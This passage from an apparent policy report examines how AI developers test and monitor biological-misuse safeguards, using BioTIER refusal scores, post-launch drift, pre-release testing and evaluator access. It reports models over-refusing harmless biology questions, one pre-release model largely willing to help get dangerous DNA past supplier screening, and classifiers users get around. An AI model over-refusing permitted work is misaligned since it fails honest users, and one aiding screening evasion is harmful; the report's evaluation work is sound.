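| Making a virus from its genetic sequence | Synthetic DNA, equipment and skill | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Private buyers and older machines |
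| Using a pathogen found in nature | A live sample and skill | Laboratories and collections that hold samples | Some pathogens are common outdoors |
| Honest but risky experiments | Suitable containment | Employers, funders and insurers | Newcomers who work outside institutions |
| Attacking software | A target with an unrepaired flaw | Maintainers and owners of the software | Flaws appear faster than repairs |

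A developer can use this comparison to decide how strict its own safeguards need to be. If every DNA supplier screened its orders reliably, a model that occasionally answered a dangerous question about a virus would add less risk than it does today. Attacks on unpatched software have no such outside check, so the model's safeguards would have to stop more of the answers that contain a working attack.

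The developer should count only controls that already work and that cover the people it is worried about. NSTM-6 won't apply in full until October 2027, and even then it won't cover a saboteur who spends private money. Until a law covers those buyers, the developer can't assume that a DNA supplier will catch the users its own safeguards miss.

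## Checking that the controls still work after release

A developer that can't count on DNA suppliers needs to know how often its own safeguards fail. They can fail by letting a dangerous answer reach a saboteur or by blocking an agronomist's harmless question. The developer has to track both errors, because it could eliminate either one by accepting far more of the other, for example by refusing every question.

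Refusals of harmless questions are easier to notice than dangerous answers. An agronomist who is refused may complain, but a saboteur who gets a useful answer will keep quiet. Unless somebody looks for dangerous answers, the developer will mostly hear that its safeguards are too strict.

Developers usually publish test results when they launch a model. These can soon be out of date, because the developer may retrain its classifiers or give access to new groups, and users may find new ways past the classifiers. The model's name stays the same, so customers and regulators may not know that anything has changed. If a safeguard weakens at a random moment and somebody tests it every $T$ days, the weakness lasts $T/2$ days on average before a test can detect it. That is about two weeks with monthly tests and six months with yearly ones, and a single test at launch can't detect a weakness that appears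 later.

### How BioTIER counts both errors

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, built a benchmark that measures both errors in biology. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and that each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
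|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of topics with the highest risk | Nobody, apart from vetted specialists testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Riskier methods that scientists also need | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

One score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that a model refuses, and the other is the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. SecureBio gives the model each prompt ten times. An explicit block by the system counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models read the response and vote on whether it contains what the user asked for. A partial answer, or one with warnings, still counts as an answer.

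The benchmark doesn't check whether an answer is correct or useful, so it can't measure uplift. It also leaves out long conversations, other languages and deliberate attempts to get past a refusal. A high refusal score therefore shows how a model responds to people who simply ask, but is weak evidence of how it would respond to a determined attacker. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis.

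The combined refusal score can also mislead. A model that refused everything in the top tier and answered everything in the middle one would score 249/398, or about 63%. Another model could score the same while answering many of the most dangerous prompts. Regulators would need a separate figure for each tier to tell these two models apart.

### Scores that moved after launch

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of dangerous prompts. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also refused harmless prompts most often. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were mainly on harmless questions close to the boundary with dangerous ones.

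The average scores hid a serious gap. One theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A gap like this could matter more than a few points on the overall score.

In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test on four models they had first tested in May, using the same prompts and scoring:

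| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by about two percentage points or less. Gemini's improvement therefore had very little effect on honest users, which suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, but none did in May, so Google had probably added the filter or made it stricter.

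SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers 6 October to 5 November, when most models' results changed little. The largest change was in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. It still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had said it was working to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

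Opus 5.5 still refused 43% of the harmless prompts in November. It probably refuses a smaller share of biologists' everyday questions, because SecureBio chose many prompts close to the boundary.

Over the same month, the share of dangerous prompts that Grok 4.7 answered rather than refused rose from 11.5% to about 20%, an increase of nearly three quarters. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to changes in what the surrounding system blocked. It can't tell from outside whether Grok's developer, xAI, meant to loosen its safeguards.

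### A weakness fixed before release

Outside testers can find more if a developer lets them switch some safeguards off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model. Some had all the safeguards planned for release, one had its biological classifiers switched off but could still refuse requests on its own, and one had no biological safeguards at all.

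SecureBio received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October. One of its tests measures whether a model will help somebody get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without classifiers, but the new one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

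The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so the weakness would not have shown up in a test of the public product. It still mattered, because a developer may switch classifiers off for vetted customers, and attackers may find a way past them. If the two layers fail independently, the share of dangerous requests that get an answer is

$$m_{\text{classifier}} \times m_{\text{model}}$$

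where each $m$ is the share that a layer misses. Suppose the classifier misses 1%. With a model that refuses only 2.1% of what reaches it, about 1% of all dangerous requests get an answer. With a model that refuses 95%, the share falls to 0.05%. In practice the same request may fool both layers, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

This is good evidence that outside testing can change a product, but weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem, because SecureBio measured the improvement with the same test that revealed the weakness. The model might still be too willing to help with some other dangerous task. SecureBio also had no power to delay the release if OpenAI had ignored its report.

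The model was capable enough for its refusals to matter. It scored about 61% on the questions it answered in a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. But SecureBio saw no clear leap in biological ability over the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra.

Developers can keep old weaknesses from returning by repeating the tests that found them. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, testing it against known methods of bypassing earlier models' safeguards. The company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users already flagged as high risk.

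### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside assessors work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because risk also depends on the procedures around the model. For misuse, relevant factors would include how quickly staff respond to an alert and whether monitoring covers every customer.

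Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to a Ukrainian account, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

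METR's right to comment on redactions lets readers judge how much a report leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. If METR could not say this about a later report, readers would know to trust that report's reassurances less.

Other assessors have weaker rights. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what assessors could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's summary of that investigation, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators.

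OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The four organizations can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, and their access will be limited to an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that the team can explain the limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

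OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

Much of this work has little to do with misuse. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Transluce is reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception. SecureBio's work is more relevant, but it tests models and doesn't examine how the developer handles real users. An assessor of a question-answering system would need different material, including samples of blocked and answered questions, the records of trusted access programmes, and notice whenever the developer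 changed a classifier.

Funding is another obstacle to evaluators' independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Developers can also decline to submit a model for testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

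### What laboratories have to report

Tests and assessments are meant to find weaknesses before those weaknesses cause damage, while incident reports record what went wrong in real use. Biology has had rules for incident reports for decades. Under the current NIH guidelines, an institution must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and the most worrying exposures immediately. Anyone who wants to read these reports has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

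The draft biosafety policy that NIH proposed in August would sort incidents by severity, according to a summary of the changes by NIH (2026). Institutions would have to tell the agency about:

- confirmed or possible infections caught in a laboratory
- any escape that could put the community at risk
- every incident in a high-containment laboratory, including possible exposures
- incidents at the next level down that need treatment specific to the microbe or toxin
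- any breach of the rules, such as working without a committee's approval.

Institutions would handle smaller incidents themselves, but they would have to post every report on a public website, using a standard form. This would make it much easier to compare laboratories and notice when the same small mistake happens in many places. The draft would apply to all relevant research at any institution that takes NIH money, even research NIH doesn't fund. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. It wouldn't cover the maize fungus, because it excludes plant pathogens that don't cause disease in people.

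AI developers could use a similar division. They might tell a regulator immediately if their AI gave a dangerous answer to a suspected saboteur or a classifier stopped working, and publish regular counts of less serious failures. A standard form could record what kind of safeguard failed, how long the failure lasted and how many people received answers.

Incident reporting is harder for AI developers than for laboratories. A laboratory worker usually knows about a spill or a needle injury, but a dangerous answer goes unnoticed until somebody searches the records. A developer that searches carefully will therefore report more incidents than a careless one, and a regulator that punished high numbers would discourage searching. Publishing a report can also reveal a weakness to attackers. The developer could send the full report to the regulator at once, then publish a version without the technical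 details after repairing the safeguard.

### How much time restriction buys

Even a safeguard that never fails protects less once people can download a model that gives the same help. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

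Other estimates are somewhat longer. Marshall and colleagues cite a general lag of four months, which the research group Epoch AI calculated in May. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its dangerous abilities. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working software attacks before releasing its parameters. A model can therefore nearly match its rivals on general tests but lag further behind on a dangerous skill, at least until someone trains the skill back in.

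The lag in biology could differ from both figures. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models on biology tests in April, but a difference in test scores doesn't translate directly into months. To estimate the lag, somebody would have to record when a closed model first reached a given biology score and when an open-weight model matched it, with refusals removed from both. Until regulators have that estimate, three to seven months is a reasonable range for planning, though the true lag could lie outside it.

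Restriction may keep some of its value after an open-weight model catches up, because not every saboteur will switch. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Many people would have to use a copy hosted by a company, which could add its own safeguards. But Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive of their 52 models answered 95% of the dangerous prompts, so a saboteur may easily find a model that will answer. Their benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers are any good.

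Suppose that unrestricted access to a new model would lead to one extra successful attack a year. A comparable open-weight model appears after a lag of $L$ years, and a share $s$ of saboteurs never switch to it. Over $t$ years, a perfect restriction would then prevent

$$L + s\,(t - L)$$

attacks. With a lag of three months and a fifth of saboteurs not switching, the restriction prevents 0.25 + 0.2 × 3.75 = 1 attack in four years, instead of four. With a lag of seven months it prevents about 1.3. The longer lag helps, but what saboteurs do afterwards matters more over this period.

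The time is valuable only if somebody uses it. Three months may be enough to repair the worst flaws in a program if its maintainers have help, but it is not enough to put a new biological control in place. The American DNA screening policy, for example, will take about 11 months from publication to apply in full.

Policy reviews are slower still. Under NIH's draft, approval of an institution's biosafety arrangements would last four years, which may suit laboratories whose hazards change slowly. If a regulator reviewed AI controls every four years, open-weight models could catch up with the frontier about 7 to 16 times between reviews. Even the two-year reviews that NTI wants for DNA screening would be too slow for AI controls.

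### When to tighten, loosen or withdraw a control

A regulator could review the general rules on a slow schedule and let events trigger changes to particular controls. Developers and regulators would agree in advance on what counts as a trigger, who must respond and how soon.

| Change | Possible triggers |
|---|---|
| Tighten | Refusals of the most dangerous prompts fall sharply; a tester finds a serious weakness; an incident shows that somebody received dangerous help |
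| Loosen | A better classifier blocks fewer harmless questions without missing more dangerous ones; an outside control begins to cover the users of concern |
| Withdraw | Tests show that freely available models give the same help, and the control now costs honest users more than the harm it prevents |

A numerical trigger has to be large enough to ignore chance. For a model that refuses 95% of BioTIER's 249 most dangerous prompts, random variation in a single run has a standard deviation of at most

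$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{249}} \approx 1.4\%$$

and averaging ten runs makes it smaller. A fall of five percentage points between monthly tests would therefore be very unlikely to happen by chance. A smaller fall might justify action if it all came from one theme, such as the theme most models missed.

Developers should tighten controls quickly and loosen them more slowly. If a tester finds that a model will help with a dangerous task, the developer can block the whole subject that day, even if the model then refuses a few agronomists with legitimate questions. Before loosening a control, the developer should repeat the tests for dangerous answers, because it can't take back an answer that a saboteur has already read. Claude Opus 5.5 is an encouraging example because it answered many more harmless prompts while its refusals of dangerous ones hardly changed.

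Withdrawing a control needs the most evidence. Suppose that a control prevents harm worth $h$ a month while no comparable open-weight model exists, and that it costs honest users $c$ a month. Once such a model appears, the control is still worthwhile only if

$$s\,h > c$$

where $s$ is again the share of saboteurs who don't switch. If $s$ is 20% and $c$ is 3, a control with $h$ equal to 10 should go, because it now prevents only 2 units of harm. A control with $h$ equal to 100 should stay, because it still prevents 20. A developer could therefore stop blocking routine questions about crop toxins once open-weight models answered them equally well, but keep blocking questions whose answers might help start a pandemic.

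The developer saves money and gains customers when it drops a control, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether an open-weight model gives the same help as its own model. An outside tester could compare the two models on the dangerous task itself, with refusals removed from both. General scores wouldn't be enough, because a model can score well overall and still be weak at the dangerous task. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the model ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its makers had deliberately weakened one of its most dangerous skills.
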